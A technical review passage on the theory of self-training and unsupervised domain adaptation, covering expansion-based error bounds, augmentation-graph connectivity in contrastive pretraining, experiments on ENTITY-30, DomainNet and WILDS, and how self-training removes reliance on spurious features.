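In the same 2020 paper, the researchers tested the parts of the objective on six shifts between image datasets. They first trained a student on pseudo-labels alone. They then added a consistency penalty on the largest difference in prediction that a small change to each image can cause. The full version also perturbs the network's hidden layers, and it lets the student drop some of the worst-fitting pseudo-labels and minimise entropy on those examples instead. The table gives accuracy on the target domain.

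| Source → target | Source model | Pseudo-labels only | With consistency | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits → house numbers | 35.8% | 38.3% | 41.7% | 46.8% |
| Handwritten digits → digits on coloured backgrounds | 57.3% | 60.7% | 79.8% | 93.8% |
| House numbers → handwritten digits | 85.4% | 92.3% | 97.6% | 98.9% |
| Synthetic digits → house numbers | 86.3% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
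| Synthetic traffic signs → real ones | 77.8% | 85.7% | 90.5% | 95.4% |
| Object photos (STL-10 → CIFAR-10) | 58.7% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 67.0% |

The consistency penalty helped on every task, with gains ranging from 0.3 percentage points on the object photos to 19 on the coloured backgrounds. Replacing the pseudo-labels with entropy minimisation, while keeping the consistency penalties, reduced accuracy to below that of the source model on five of the six tasks.

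The figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used labelled target data to choose the settings and the best point in training, and most results come from a single run. Self-training can improve a model even when the theorem's conditions are not met. It helped on three tasks where the source model was wrong more than 40% of the time, well above the theorem's limit of one third.

### Limits of the theorem

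Theorem 4.3 describes the global minimiser, the classifier with the lowest value of the objective, but gradient descent may stop elsewhere. The general inequality helps a little, because a student with a low enough objective must be accurate however it was trained. Amini and colleagues describe another analysis that covers gradient descent. It also requires the teacher's error to be below a fixed constant, and the number of unlabelled examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of input variables.

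Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point to two further difficulties. The weights in the objective contain the expansion factor c, so whoever trains the student has to know c in advance. Also, R counts an example as inconsistent if even one altered version changes the prediction, and ordinary networks rarely give the same prediction on every altered version. Lang and colleagues prove versions of the result for students whose prediction on an example matches their predictions on most of its neighbours instead of all of them, but these versions require expansion to hold even after a small share of the links is removed.

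They also tested an adapted form of the original condition on film reviews, with a crude teacher that looked only for the words "incredible" and "horrible". For negative reviews, the measured expansion was high enough, and the student's error was 4%, compared with the teacher's 11%. For positive reviews, it was too low, and the student's error was 35%, compared with the teacher's 33%. These results fit the theory, but they come from only two classes in one dataset.

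Later work has extended the theorem without removing its main requirements. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) adapts it to settings where some errors are weighted more heavily than others, and still requires expansion by a factor of more than 3. *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) applies it to data where some classes are much rarer than others.

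Under distribution shift, the requirement of a mostly correct teacher is the hardest to meet. The bound rises steeply with the teacher's error even with the best possible expansion and no links between classes, because c cannot exceed 1/a. In this best case, the student's error is at most 0.5% if the teacher is wrong on 5% of every class, 5.3% if it is wrong on 15%, and 25.7% if it is wrong on 30%. The theorem no longer applies if the teacher's error exceeds one third.

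The theorem places no limit on how different the source and target domains can be, as long as the source model is accurate enough on the target. But a large shift tends to make the source model inaccurate there. This is Cai and colleagues' main objection, and they start instead from a teacher that is informative only on the source domain and may be entirely wrong on the target.

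## Can labels reach target groups that the source model gets wrong?

Suppose the labelled source data contain poodles, the target data contain Labradors, and the source model labels every Labrador "cat". Theorem 4.3 does not apply, because it requires the teacher to label more than two thirds of every target class correctly. Cai and colleagues avoid this requirement by using the teacher's labels only on the source data, in this case the poodles. The label "dog" then reaches the Labradors through poodle and Labrador photos that resemble each other.

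### Pairing source and target groups

The analysis divides each domain into groups and pairs every source group with a target group of the same class. The groups can be very narrow. One of the paper's examples pairs poodles eating dog food with Labradors eating meat. Only the proof uses these pairs, so the algorithm can be run without knowing them.

Each pair must expand as a unit, with each of its two groups counting for half of the pair's probability. Any set that holds at most half of the pair's probability must expand by a factor c greater than 1, counting only neighbours within the pair.

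This condition requires the two domains to be connected. If the poodles and Labradors do not overlap, the Labradors make up half of the pair. With c = 1.5, their neighbourhood must contain 75% of the pair, so the additional 25% must be poodles. Half of all the poodles must therefore have a Labrador neighbour. In general, at least a share c − 1 of the source group must have neighbours in the target group, and once c reaches 2, practically all of it must. Two clusters with no neighbours in each other fail the condition for every c, however well connected each one is internally.

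Within a class, the condition is weaker than the one in Theorem 4.3, which required any separate breed to make up a large part of its class. Here, a pair of terrier groups can be arbitrarily small and have no links to the poodles and Labradors.

### Copying the teacher only on the source

The algorithm considers only classifiers whose inconsistency on an equal mix of source and target data is at most μ. From these, it picks the one that agrees with the teacher most often on the source data.

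The cap μ has to be higher than the inconsistency of the true labels, so that the perfect classifier is one of the candidates, but setting it too high weakens the guarantee. Whoever runs the algorithm must choose μ without target labels.

In every source group, the teacher must give the true label more often than any other label, by a margin of at least γ. If it labels 70% of the poodles "dog", 20% "cat" and 10% "fox", its margin on poodles is 0.5. The true class doesn't need a majority. If the teacher labels 40% of the poodles "dog" and splits the rest evenly between three other classes, the margin is 0.2, although 60% of the labels are wrong.

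Suppose the teacher with the 70/20/10 split labels all the Labradors "cat". The correct student, which labels both breeds "dog", disagrees with the teacher on 30% of the poodles. A student that labels both breeds "cat" disagrees on 80% of them. A student that labels the poodles "dog" and the Labradors "cat" also disagrees on 30% of the poodles, so agreement with the teacher on the poodles cannot distinguish it from the correct student.

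The cap on inconsistent examples can rule out this split. Two neighbours share an altered version, so if they get different labels, at least one of them is inconsistent. Let V be the set of consistent Labradors labelled "cat", with its size measured as a share of the pair. With c = 1.5, the neighbours of V that lie outside V have a total size of at least V/2, and all of them must be inconsistent. If a share z of the pair is inconsistent, V is at least 0.5 − z, so z is at least (0.5 − z)/2, which means z is at least one sixth. If the pair makes up 10% of the data, splitting it makes at least 1.7% of all examples inconsistent, far above a cap of, say, 0.1%.

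This comparison doesn't use the teacher's labels for the Labradors, so they can all be wrong. But a pair making up only 0.5% of the data might add as little as 0.08% to the inconsistency, which is within the cap. The algorithm can therefore leave a small group entirely mislabelled, and the theorem limits only the total size of such groups.

The margin matters for a similar reason. If the teacher had labelled most of the poodles "cat", the best student under the cap would label both breeds "cat", and the links would carry the mistake into the target.

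*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and found that the strong models usually fell further short of their potential when the weaker models had been trained on a different distribution from the data they labelled.

### The bound and its proof

Let r be the largest ratio, over all pairs, of the target group's probability in its domain to the source group's probability in its own. Theorem 2.1 states that

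target error ≤ max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) · 8rμ/γ.

The teacher's error on the target does not appear, and the bound shrinks to zero as μ does. The proof has three lemmas.

The student gives almost every pair a single label. A pair's minority is the set of examples whose predictions differ from the most common class among the pair's consistent examples. Consistent neighbours always get the same class, so consistent minority examples can have only inconsistent neighbours outside their own set, and these make up at most μ of the data. By expansion, the outside neighbours of a set of size V have total size at least (c − 1)V, or at least V if the set's neighbourhood fills the pair. So V is at most the larger of μ/(c − 1) and μ. With many classes, the minority can exceed half of a pair, so the proof splits it in two and bounds each part. Adding the inconsistent examples, which are at most another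 μ, gives a total of at most C = max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) · μ.

**The student differs greatly from the teacher on only a few source groups.** The perfect classifier is a candidate, so the student's overall disagreement with the teacher cannot exceed the teacher's source error. Call a source group bad if the student's disagreement there exceeds the teacher's error by more than γ/2. Lower disagreement on the other groups must offset this excess. The true class is already the teacher's most common label in those groups, so switching to another single label would not lower disagreement. Only minority examples can lower it, and they make up at most 2C of the source. The bad groups therefore make up at most 4C/γ of the source.

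Few target groups can end up with the wrong label. Counting every target group paired with a bad source group as entirely wrong adds at most 4rC/γ to the error. In any other pair, giving the whole source group a wrong label would raise disagreement by at least γ, twice what the definition allows. So if the main label is wrong, at least γ/2 of the source group must belong to the minority. Since the minority is small, these pairs and the stray errors in correctly labelled pairs add at most another 4rC/γ. The total is at most 8rC/γ, the bound in the theorem.

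### How demanding is it?

If every pair is equally common in both domains (r = 1), the margin is 0.5 and c is at least 2, the bound on target error is 48μ. An inconsistency μ of 0.1% then limits the error to 4.8%, but 1% limits it only to 48%, and the bound exceeds 100% when μ is above about 2.1%.

An inconsistency of 1% is easy to reach, because one misleading crop is enough to make a photo count as inconsistent. The other quantities can lower the bound only to 24μ, since expansion beyond c = 2 does not reduce it further, r cannot fall below 1, and even a perfect teacher has a margin of only 1. They can easily raise it, though. In the earlier example where motorcycles go from half of the vehicles to 90%, r is 1.8, and an inconsistency of 0.1% gives a bound of 8.6%. With r back at 1 and c = 1.1, the same inconsistency gives a bound of 34%.

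The constants are large partly because of the proof rather than the problem. With two classes, for example, the minority never exceeds half of a pair, so the proof doesn't need the split and 48μ drops to 32μ. The constants are still too large to predict a real model's accuracy, so I read the theorem mainly as showing which quantities have to be small.

A second theorem requires expansion only for sets with a total probability of at least q, so the harm from tiny isolated clusters is limited by their size. By the same lemmas, the target error is then at most (2 max(q, μ) + μ) · 8r/γ. The theorem as printed has an extra factor of μ, which neither the lemmas nor the paper's finite-sample version supports. With q = 0.5%, μ = 0.1%, r = 1 and a margin of γ = 0.5, the bound is 17.6%.

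Both theorems assume that training finds the best classifier under the cap, and Cai and colleagues leave open how to find it. *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation* (2021) also proves a guarantee under expansion for a different modification of self-training, and constructs cases where the standard loop fails.

### Are the links strong enough?

How strong the links between domains must be depends on the links between classes. If some crops of dog photos look like crops of cat photos, even the perfect classifier is inconsistent on them, so μ, the cap on inconsistency, has to be higher. A student that separates dog photos from dog sketches can then stay under the cap more easily. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Separability*, therefore read the theory as requiring stronger links between dog photos and dog sketches than between dog photos and cat photos. They argue that this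 requirement rules out domains that are far apart.

They also point to an experiment with classifiers trained on pretrained features. A classifier that separated dogs from cats in photos also worked on sketches, and one that separated photos from sketches of dogs also worked on cats. Cai and colleagues' condition can explain only one of these results, because the first requires dog photos to have stronger links to dog sketches than to cat photos, and the second requires the reverse.

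Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) estimated the strength of such links on real images in *Connect, Not Collapse*. They trained a classifier to tell augmented images from two groups apart, and took a high error rate as a sign that the groups overlap. The theory requires a higher error for the same class in different domains than for different classes in the same domain. This held on Living-17, where the domains contain different subtypes of the same animals (36.6% against 21.4%), but not on DomainNet, where the domains are styles such as photos and sketches (27.4% against 32.9%). When the researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained image model, instead of training from scratch, the DomainNet errors fell to 4.6% and 1.4%, which meets the requirement. The estimates support the theory for subpopulation shift but leave it unsettled for differences in style.

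*ProCal* (2026) warns that a shift can distort which examples are close together, so enforcing agreement between neighbours may adapt the model to the wrong structure.

Lang and colleagues' objection to strict consistency also applies to the cap. They also prove a bound for examples that receive no pseudo-label. In their film-review experiment, the teacher gave no label to reviews that contained neither of its two keywords. The student's worst error on these reviews over five runs was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, against bounds of 37% and 33%. Labels therefore did reach examples that the teacher had left unlabeled, although missing labels are an easier starting point than wrong ones.

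### Bridging groups that do not touch

Even if no poodle photo resembles any Labrador photo, a third set of unlabelled photos may connect them. For example, photos of crosses between the two breeds could include some close to the poodles, some close to the Labradors, and others in between.

Theorem 3.1 covers this case. Each pair now lies inside a larger group of the same class in the third dataset, and only that larger group has to expand. The algorithm still copies the teacher on the source, but it measures inconsistency on the third dataset. A new constant κ describes how thinly this dataset covers the original groups: no set of examples may be more than κ times as probable in the source or target group as it is in the larger group. The bound becomes

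target error ≤ max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) · 4κrμ/γ.

If the third dataset is an equal mix of source and target, κ is 2 and the formula reduces to Theorem 2.1. If the larger group is instead 20% poodles, 20% Labradors and 60% crosses, κ is 5, and with r = 1, a margin of 0.5 and c of at least 2, the bound is 120μ. For an inconsistency of 0.1%, the bound on the error rises from 4.8% to 12%. A larger share of crosses therefore weakens the guarantee, and ambiguous photos among them would also raise μ.

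The same theorem covers several source domains, not all of which need labels. Cai and colleagues did not test the bridging case, but Shen and colleagues' experiments with contrastive pretraining offer indirect evidence. Adding unlabelled images from other domains raised average target accuracy on DomainNet from 44.9% to 51.7%, though the gain might have come simply from having more data. A second experiment, on Living-17, controlled for the amount of data. The researchers pretrained only on the images whose domain was easiest to recognise, which removed those most likely to connect the domains. Target accuracy was consistently lower than with random subsets of the same size.

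Without links between neighbours, a method needs a different assumption, such as one about whole distributions. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) considers a source that lacks one combination of label and background, such as cows on sand. It assumes that images with a given label and background have the same distribution in both domains, and uses this to estimate how common each combination is in the target. Zhou (2026), in *Black-Box Assisted Regression*, still cites the earlier theory as a guarantee for self-training under subpopulation shift.

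### The ENTITY-30 experiment

Cai and colleagues tested label propagation in 2021 on ENTITY-30, which sorts ImageNet photos into 30 broad classes. Each class has eight subclasses, such as flies and leafhoppers for insects. A random split puts some subclasses in the source and the rest in the target. The source had about 157,000 labelled photos and the target about 150,000 unlabelled ones.

They used FixMatch, a method from semi-supervised learning. If the model is at least 95% confident in its prediction on a lightly altered photo, FixMatch takes that prediction as a hard pseudo-label and trains the model to give the same answer on a heavily altered version. The comparison included DANN and MDD, which try to make source and target features indistinguishable. All the models started from features that SwAV, a contrastive pretraining method, had learned from unlabelled ImageNet photos.

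| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source training only | 91.9% | 56.7% |
| DANN | 92.8% | 61.0% |
| MDD | 92.7% | 64.0% |
| FixMatch | 90.9% | 72.6% |

FixMatch gained almost 16 percentage points on the target and lost one on the source. Part of the gain came from a step that pushes the mix of predicted classes towards that of the labelled data. Without this step, FixMatch reached 68.5%, so the step accounts for nearly half of its lead over MDD. ENTITY-30 has roughly balanced classes in both domains by design, which makes the step safer here than on data where the class mix changes.

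The experiment is only a loose test of the theorem. FixMatch has no hard cap on inconsistency, and it does use pseudo-labels on the target, where the source model was already right more than half the time. The results are also averaged over all classes, so we cannot tell whether accuracy recovered on any subclass that the source model mostly got wrong.

The researchers applied FixMatch after MDD on two older benchmarks whose domains differ mainly in style, hoping that matching the features first would create the missing overlap. Average accuracy rose only from 89.2% to 89.8% on Office-31 and from 68.0% to 69.6% on Office-Home.

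The shared SwAV features make it hard to tell how much of FixMatch's performance came from pretraining. In *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) later tested FixMatch and contrastive pretraining separately and together on ENTITY-30, without any ready-made pretrained model. Source training alone reached 55.8% on the target. FixMatch from scratch reached 66.4%, contrastive pretraining without self-training reached 66.0%, and the combination reached 72.0%.

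## Do pretrained features connect the same class across domains?

On ENTITY-30, contrastive pretraining without pseudo-labels did about as well as FixMatch trained from scratch. Contrastive pretraining uses unlabelled images to train a network to produce similar features for two augmented versions of one image and different features for versions of different images. A classifier then learns from the features of labelled source examples. If it also works on the target, the features must place each target class on the same side of the boundary as the matching source class. Such a classifier can also serve as the first teacher for self-training.

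### The augmentation graph

*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) uses an augmentation graph to describe what this pretraining learns. Its nodes are all the augmented images the data distribution could produce. The weight of the edge between two nodes is the probability that a randomly drawn image, augmented twice, yields that pair. Two blurred crops of brown fur may share an edge, while a crop of a dog's face and a crop of a cat's face practically never do. Like expansion, the graph is defined over the whole population, not just the training images.

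Their version of the contrastive loss is

−2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²],

where E is an average, f(x) is the list of k features for an augmented image x, x⁺ is another augmentation of the same original, and x⁻ comes from an independently drawn one. The first term rewards similar features for x and x⁺, and the second stops unrelated images from lining up. They prove that the best features are the k leading eigenvectors of the graph, up to changes that a linear classifier can undo. An eigenvector gives every node a number, such that averaging over each node's edges multiplies all the numbers by one constant, the eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is high when linked nodes have similar numbers, so the leading eigenvectors pick out groups with many edges inside them and few leading out.

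A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on fixed features, can therefore separate the classes if few edges cross between them and there are enough features. But this guarantee assumes that the probe is trained and tested on the same distribution. For a probe trained on sketches to work on photos, the boundary it learns between classes of sketches must also separate the same classes of photos. *Beyond Separability* (HaoChen et al.) calls this property linear transferability. It can fail even if dog sketches, cat sketches, dog photos and cat photos form four separate clusters, because the line between the two sketch clusters could put the cat photos on the dog side.

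### Clocks and butterflies

Shen and colleagues explain when the clusters line up, using four connectivities. Each is the typical edge weight between examples that have:

- the same class and domain (ρ)
- the same class but different domains (α)
- the same domain but different classes (β)
- different classes and different domains (γ)

Their condition is that α and β both exceed γ, and that ρ exceeds α and β. The first part means that augmentation must be less likely to turn a clock sketch into something like a butterfly photo than into something like a clock photo or a butterfly sketch.

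Their smallest example has one node for each combination of clock or butterfly with sketch or photo. Only the sketches have labels. For easy arithmetic, let ρ = 0.6, α = 0.2, β = 0.15 and γ = 0.05, so that the edges at each node add up to 1. The graph then has four eigenvectors:

| Eigenvector | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
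| Constant | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | ρ + α + β + γ = 1 |
| Class | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | ρ + α − β − γ = 0.6 |
| Domain | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | ρ + β − α − γ = 0.5 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | ρ + γ − α − β = 0.3 |

Pretraining with three features keeps the first three rows and drops the interaction. Each feature is the eigenvector times the square root of its eigenvalue, so the class feature is ±0.77 and the domain feature is ±0.71. The two sketches differ only in the class feature, so a probe that separates them with the widest margin puts all its weight on that feature. The class feature has the same sign for a clock photo as for a clock sketch, so the probe labels both photos correctly. The domain feature still separates the domains perfectly, but the probe gives it no weight.

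Swapping α and γ gives clock sketches stronger links to butterfly photos than to clock photos. The class eigenvalue falls to 0.3 and the interaction eigenvalue rises to 0.6, so pretraining drops the class feature and keeps the interaction feature. The interaction feature also separates the two sketches, but its sign flips between domains, so the probe gets both photos wrong.

Violating the other half of the condition is less harmful. Suppose α stays at 0.2 but β and γ become 0.05 and 0.15. Pretraining then drops the domain feature and keeps the class and interaction features, and the probe uses both. If we score each image by its dot product with the difference between the two sketches' features, the clock sketch scores 2.2 and the clock photo 0.2, whereas both score 1.2 in the original example. The photo still gets the right label, but a little noise could change that label.

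### From four nodes to a theorem

The general version has r classes and two domains, with n examples for each combination. Edges appear at random with probabilities ρ, α, β and γ, a set-up called a stochastic block model. Pretraining learns r + 1 features, enough for the constant, the domain and the r − 1 directions that separate r classes. Theorem 1 of Shen and colleagues bounds the target error of a source-trained probe by a constant divided by n·(min(α, β) − γ)². The constant depends on the number of classes and the probe's regularisation. The bound quadruples when the gap between γ and the smaller of α and β halves.

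A block model assumes that all examples in a group have the same expected links, which isn't true of real images. HaoChen and colleagues drop this assumption and the requirement that β exceed γ, but they still need same-class links across domains to be stronger than links that change both class and domain. Their first theorem requires every target example to have at least a share s of its edge weight on links to source examples of its own class, and several times as much weight there as on links to any other source class (a factor of eight is enough).

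The theorem applies once the share s reaches 8ε², provided no example has more than a share ε of its edge weight going outside its own group. With ε = 1%, s needs to be only 0.08%. The bound is not useful at this minimum, but it shrinks exponentially as s·q²/ε² grows. Here q measures how well each group is connected internally. Any part of a group, up to half of it, must have at least a share q of its edge weight going to the rest of the group.

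A second theorem places its requirement on group averages instead of on every target example. Its bound falls only in inverse proportion to the ratio of right-class to wrong-class links. The theorem also needs the links inside each group, because without them a group could contain an isolated part that no source-trained probe can classify reliably.

The probe in these theorems averages the source features of each class and compares a target example with those averages, after multiplying by a power of the features' covariance matrix. This approximates classifying the example by a random walk on the graph, choosing the class whose source examples the walk is most likely to reach. In the original four-node example, one step from the clock photo leads to the clock sketch with probability 0.2 and to the butterfly sketch with probability 0.05. After two steps, the probabilities are 0.255 and 0.12.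 Longer walks therefore separate the classes less clearly, but they also reduce the influence of whatever the features failed to capture. Going from one step to two reduces the dropped interaction's eigenvalue from 0.3 to 0.09, but the class eigenvalue only from 0.6 to 0.36.

In the 2022 experiments, this probe was much more accurate on the target than an ordinary linear probe. On Living-17, the ordinary probe reached 54.7% on the target, while the one-step and two-step versions of this probe reached 67.4% and 72.0%. On ENTITY-30, the figures were 46.4%, 62.3% and 65.1%. All three probes used the same features, so the probe can cause much of the error that seems to come from the features. The one-step version was less accurate than the ordinary probe on the source, so choosing between those two by source accuracy would have meant choosing the one that did worse on the target.

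### Separate domains, shared classes

The theory predicts that features can be good even if they reveal an image's domain. In 2022, Shen and colleagues compared SwAV with the domain-matching method DANN, using the same augmentations for both. On DomainNet, a linear classifier trained to identify an image's domain had an error rate of 8% on SwAV's features and 14% on DANN's. SwAV's features separated two domains about as easily as two classes. Yet average target accuracy was nearly the same, at 44.9% for SwAV and 45.8% for DANN.

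Matching the domains can also leave target points misclassified, even when the matching succeeds. The paper constructs an example with two labelled source points and six target points. Augmenting a source point can't reach two of the target points. DANN can make the domains indistinguishable while swapping the classes of those two points, which gives a target error of one third. Contrastive features classify all six target points correctly, because those two are linked to other target points that are linked to the source.

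The researchers also looked for separate class and domain axes in SwAV's features. They trained linear classifiers for class and for domain and compared their weights using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine between class and domain classifiers was below 0.02, but this is weak evidence of separate axes because two random directions in a space with 2,000 dimensions are about that close to perpendicular. Comparing class classifiers trained on the source with those trained on the target is more informative. Their cosine was 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet, which is well above chance but far from 1.

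### Measuring the links

Shen and colleagues estimated these connectivities with the classifier test from the previous section, in which a higher error means a stronger link. Qu and Xie (2024) repeated this in *Connect Later* on two datasets from WILDS, a collection of realistic shifts. In iWildCam, the task is to name the animal in photos from automatic cameras, and the target photos come from new cameras. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in tissue slides, and the target slides come from new hospitals.

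| Data | Same class, different domain (α) | Same domain, different class (β) | Both different (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 36.6% | 21.4% | 19.6% |
| DomainNet | 27.4% | 32.9% | 25.1% |
| DomainNet, using CLIP | 4.6% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| iWildCam | 11.6% | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Camelyon17 | 16.0% | 19.8% | 15.2% |

Every row except iWildCam meets the condition. The sizes of the estimates are much less certain than their order. On the same DomainNet images, α is 1.09 times γ with classifiers trained from scratch and about 8.5 times γ with a fine-tuned CLIP model. Classifiers trained from scratch on a few images make errors for lack of data, which inflates all three estimates.

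Shen and colleagues then tested whether the ratios α/γ and β/γ predict how well SwAV transfers between DomainNet's four styles. For the 12 combinations of source and target, they fitted the formula (α/γ)^14.9 · (β/γ)^2.7 to the gain in accuracy over the worst source for that target. The fit had an R² of 0.78. The same kind of formula had an R² of 0.79 and 0.60 for two other contrastive methods, but averaged only 0.21 for methods without contrastive pretraining. So connectivity seems to matter particularly for contrastive features, as the theory predicts.

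The formula itself probably doesn't extend beyond DomainNet. The 12 transfers cover six pairs of styles, each in both directions, so α/γ takes only six values, all between 1.04 and 1.20. The exponent is 14.9, so a 10% increase in α/γ would quadruple the predicted gain.

The Living-17 experiment from the previous section is better evidence of cause and effect. Leaving out the images most likely to connect the domains lowered target accuracy by 4 to 16 percentage points compared with using random subsets. However, the experiment covered only the four of the 17 classes in which a classifier could recognise the domain more than 70% of the time.

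Another of their comparisons suggests that the links between domains are less important. On Living-17, target accuracy was 62.7% after pretraining on source images alone, 70.4% on target images alone and 75.1% on both. Pretraining on target images alone provides no examples of how the two domains connect, yet it produced 7.7 of the 12.4 points of improvement. Adding the source images raised accuracy by another 4.7 points on Living-17 and by only 1.7 on ENTITY-30, and some of these gains may come from the larger amount of data.

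### The camera traps

Contrastive pretraining barely helps on iWildCam. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested methods that use unlabelled data, including self-training and contrastive pretraining, on eight datasets and found clear successes only on Camelyon17 and a set of satellite images. Shen and colleagues suggested that connectivity might explain the failure on iWildCam, and Qu and Xie tested that explanation. In their experiments, pretraining with SwAV raised target accuracy on Camelyon17 from 65.2% to 91.4%, but on iWildCam it raised the F1 score, averaged over species, only from 30.4 to 31.2.

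They attribute the difference to γ exceeding β on iWildCam. This is consistent with the four-node example, where the same violation leaves the photo with a thin margin. But the violation is small, 7.6% against 7.1%, and is averaged over only 15 pairs of groups. The other half of the condition favors iWildCam, where α is 1.53 times γ, compared with 1.05 times on Camelyon17. iWildCam should therefore be the easier case under both the weaker condition of HaoChen and colleagues and the formula fitted to DomainNet. Either links within a domain matter more than the later theory implies, or these averages miss something. iWildCam has 182 species and very different backgrounds, so a few badly connected species could matter a great deal.

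Qu and Xie add the missing links after pretraining, using augmentations designed for the shift. For iWildCam, they paste an animal from one labelled photo onto backgrounds from other cameras that have recorded the same species. Fine-tuning the pretrained network on these images beat both ordinary fine-tuning and training with the same augmentations but no pretraining. Unlike cropping and blurring, these augmentations require someone who knows how the domains differ.

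### Source probes still trail target probes

If features transferred perfectly, a probe trained on source labels would be as accurate on the target as one trained on target labels. Garg and colleagues compared the two in 2023, averaging over their benchmark datasets. Contrastive pretraining raised the accuracy of probes trained on target labels by about 14 percentage points, so it does improve the features. But probes trained on source labels were still significantly less accurate on the target than those trained on target labels. Self-training narrowed this gap, mostly by improving the source-trained probe rather than the features.

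Garg and colleagues object that the connectivity conditions may not hold when augmentations don't fully mask spurious features. The four-node example suggests that transfer can be imperfect even when the conditions hold. If pretraining can keep a fourth feature, it keeps the interaction, and the source probe uses it because it helps separate sketches. On the same scale as before, the clock sketch then scores 1.8 and the clock photo 0.6. Real networks can keep thousands of features, some of which will be useful only on the source.

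### Newer pretrained models

*Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) links images of the same class whose features are closer than a threshold, and computes a score that is lower when the graph is better connected. On PACS, a benchmark of image styles, features from a pretrained model scored 0.54, compared with 1.37 for features from ordinary supervised training. On Terra, another set of camera-trap photos, the scores were 0.63 and 3.31. This suggests that pretraining can connect a class even across cameras. But the graph contains only links within a class, so the score doesn't measure how those compare with links to other classes, which the theory depends on.

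Distance between domains is harmless only if pretraining has aligned them. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) pretrained a network on clean CIFAR-10 photos and tested it on corrupted versions. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with how far a corruption moved the average features of each class, across 15 kinds of corruption and five levels of severity. The network had never trained on corrupted images, so nothing in its training would have kept their features on the right side of the class boundary.

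Removing domain information throughout the network seems to hurt CLIP. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), fine-tuning CLIP with DANN gave worse results on unfamiliar domains than ordinary fine-tuning. A method that keeps domain information in the features but makes the final decision independent of it did better than both. Separate class and domain axes would allow this. However, CLIP's good transfer is hard to interpret because its enormous training set may already contain images from the "unseen" domains.

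In text classification, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, trained small classifiers on customer reviews, using frozen features from Qwen3-Embedding, a family of language models, and from FinBERT, a model pretrained on financial text. On film reviews, the classifiers transferred well without adaptation, and no adaptation method changed the F1 score by more than 0.006. On financial news, the classifier scored only 0.31 with features from the smallest Qwen model, but 0.90 with features from FinBERT. Adding DANN raised the Qwen score to 0.39 and lowered the FinBERT score to 0.80.

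This difference seems to depend on whether pretraining had already connected the two kinds of text, but the study did not measure connectivity. The financial test set also has only 93 examples. Without adaptation, the largest Qwen model averaged 0.42 on it, while a model half its size averaged 0.63.

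## When does self-training remove reliance on a spurious feature?

Chen and colleagues asked whether self-training on unlabelled target data can stop a classifier from relying on spurious features, such as the grass behind a cow. In one of their motivating examples, biased sampling has made race correlate with reoffending in the labelled records used to predict whether people will reoffend, although the two are not correlated in the population. Collecting labels for an unbiased sample may be impractical, but unlabelled records are often available.

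"Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift" proves that self-training can drive the weight on a spurious feature to zero in a linear model, even though nothing in the loss penalises that feature directly. The source and target do not have to be close, but the starting classifier has to be good and the target data have to be suitably spread out.

### Signal plus noise

The model scores an input with signal features x₁ and spurious features x₂ as s = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. The spurious features correlate with the label in the source, but in the target they are Gaussian with mean zero and independent of both the label and x₁.

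On the target, the spurious features therefore only add random noise to the score. Let m = w₁·x₁ be the signal's contribution and σ the standard deviation of the noise w₂·x₂. Scaling up w₂ increases σ, and σ is zero only if the model ignores the spurious features.

Training minimises the simplified entropy loss exp(−|s|) and rescales the weights to length one after every step. The algorithm uses no information about which features are spurious. These features need not be separate inputs, because the proof still holds if a rotation mixes signal and spurious features in every measured value.

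### How noise changes the loss

Suppose the signal is 3 and the noise is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The score is then 4 or 2, with losses of 0.018 and 0.135, which average 0.077, compared with 0.050 without noise. The average is higher because the loss curve gets steeper as the score approaches zero, so a drop in confidence raises the loss more than an equal rise lowers it. If the signal is 0 instead, the loss without noise is 1, its maximum, and noise of either sign reduces it to 0.37.

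Gaussian noise has the same effect:

| Signal m | No noise | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

Examples with a strong signal therefore push the model to rely less on the spurious features, while examples with a signal near 0 push it to rely on them more. Cutting the noise from 1 to 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.025 on each example with a signal of 3 and raises it by 0.176 on each example with a signal of 0. The average loss falls only if the strong-signal examples outnumber the others by more than about seven to one.

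Chen and colleagues give a formula in their appendix for how fast the loss changes with σ at a given m. Averaged over all target examples, the rate is σ(L − 2f), where L is the average loss and f is the density of scores at zero. Training therefore shrinks w₂ whenever L is greater than 2f, which requires few scores close to the decision boundary. The same gradient step lengthens w₁, because a stronger signal makes predictions more confident. After rescaling, the spurious features have a smaller share of the weights.

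None of this uses the true labels, so removing the noise can make a prediction better or worse. If an image has m = 1 and σ = 1, its colour or background gives it the wrong label 16% of the time, and removing that noise makes the prediction reliably correct. If m is −1 instead, the image gets the right label only by chance, 16% of the time, and removing the noise makes the prediction reliably wrong. Accuracy improves only if m starts with the correct sign on enough images, so the starting classifier matters even when training removes reliance on the spurious feature.

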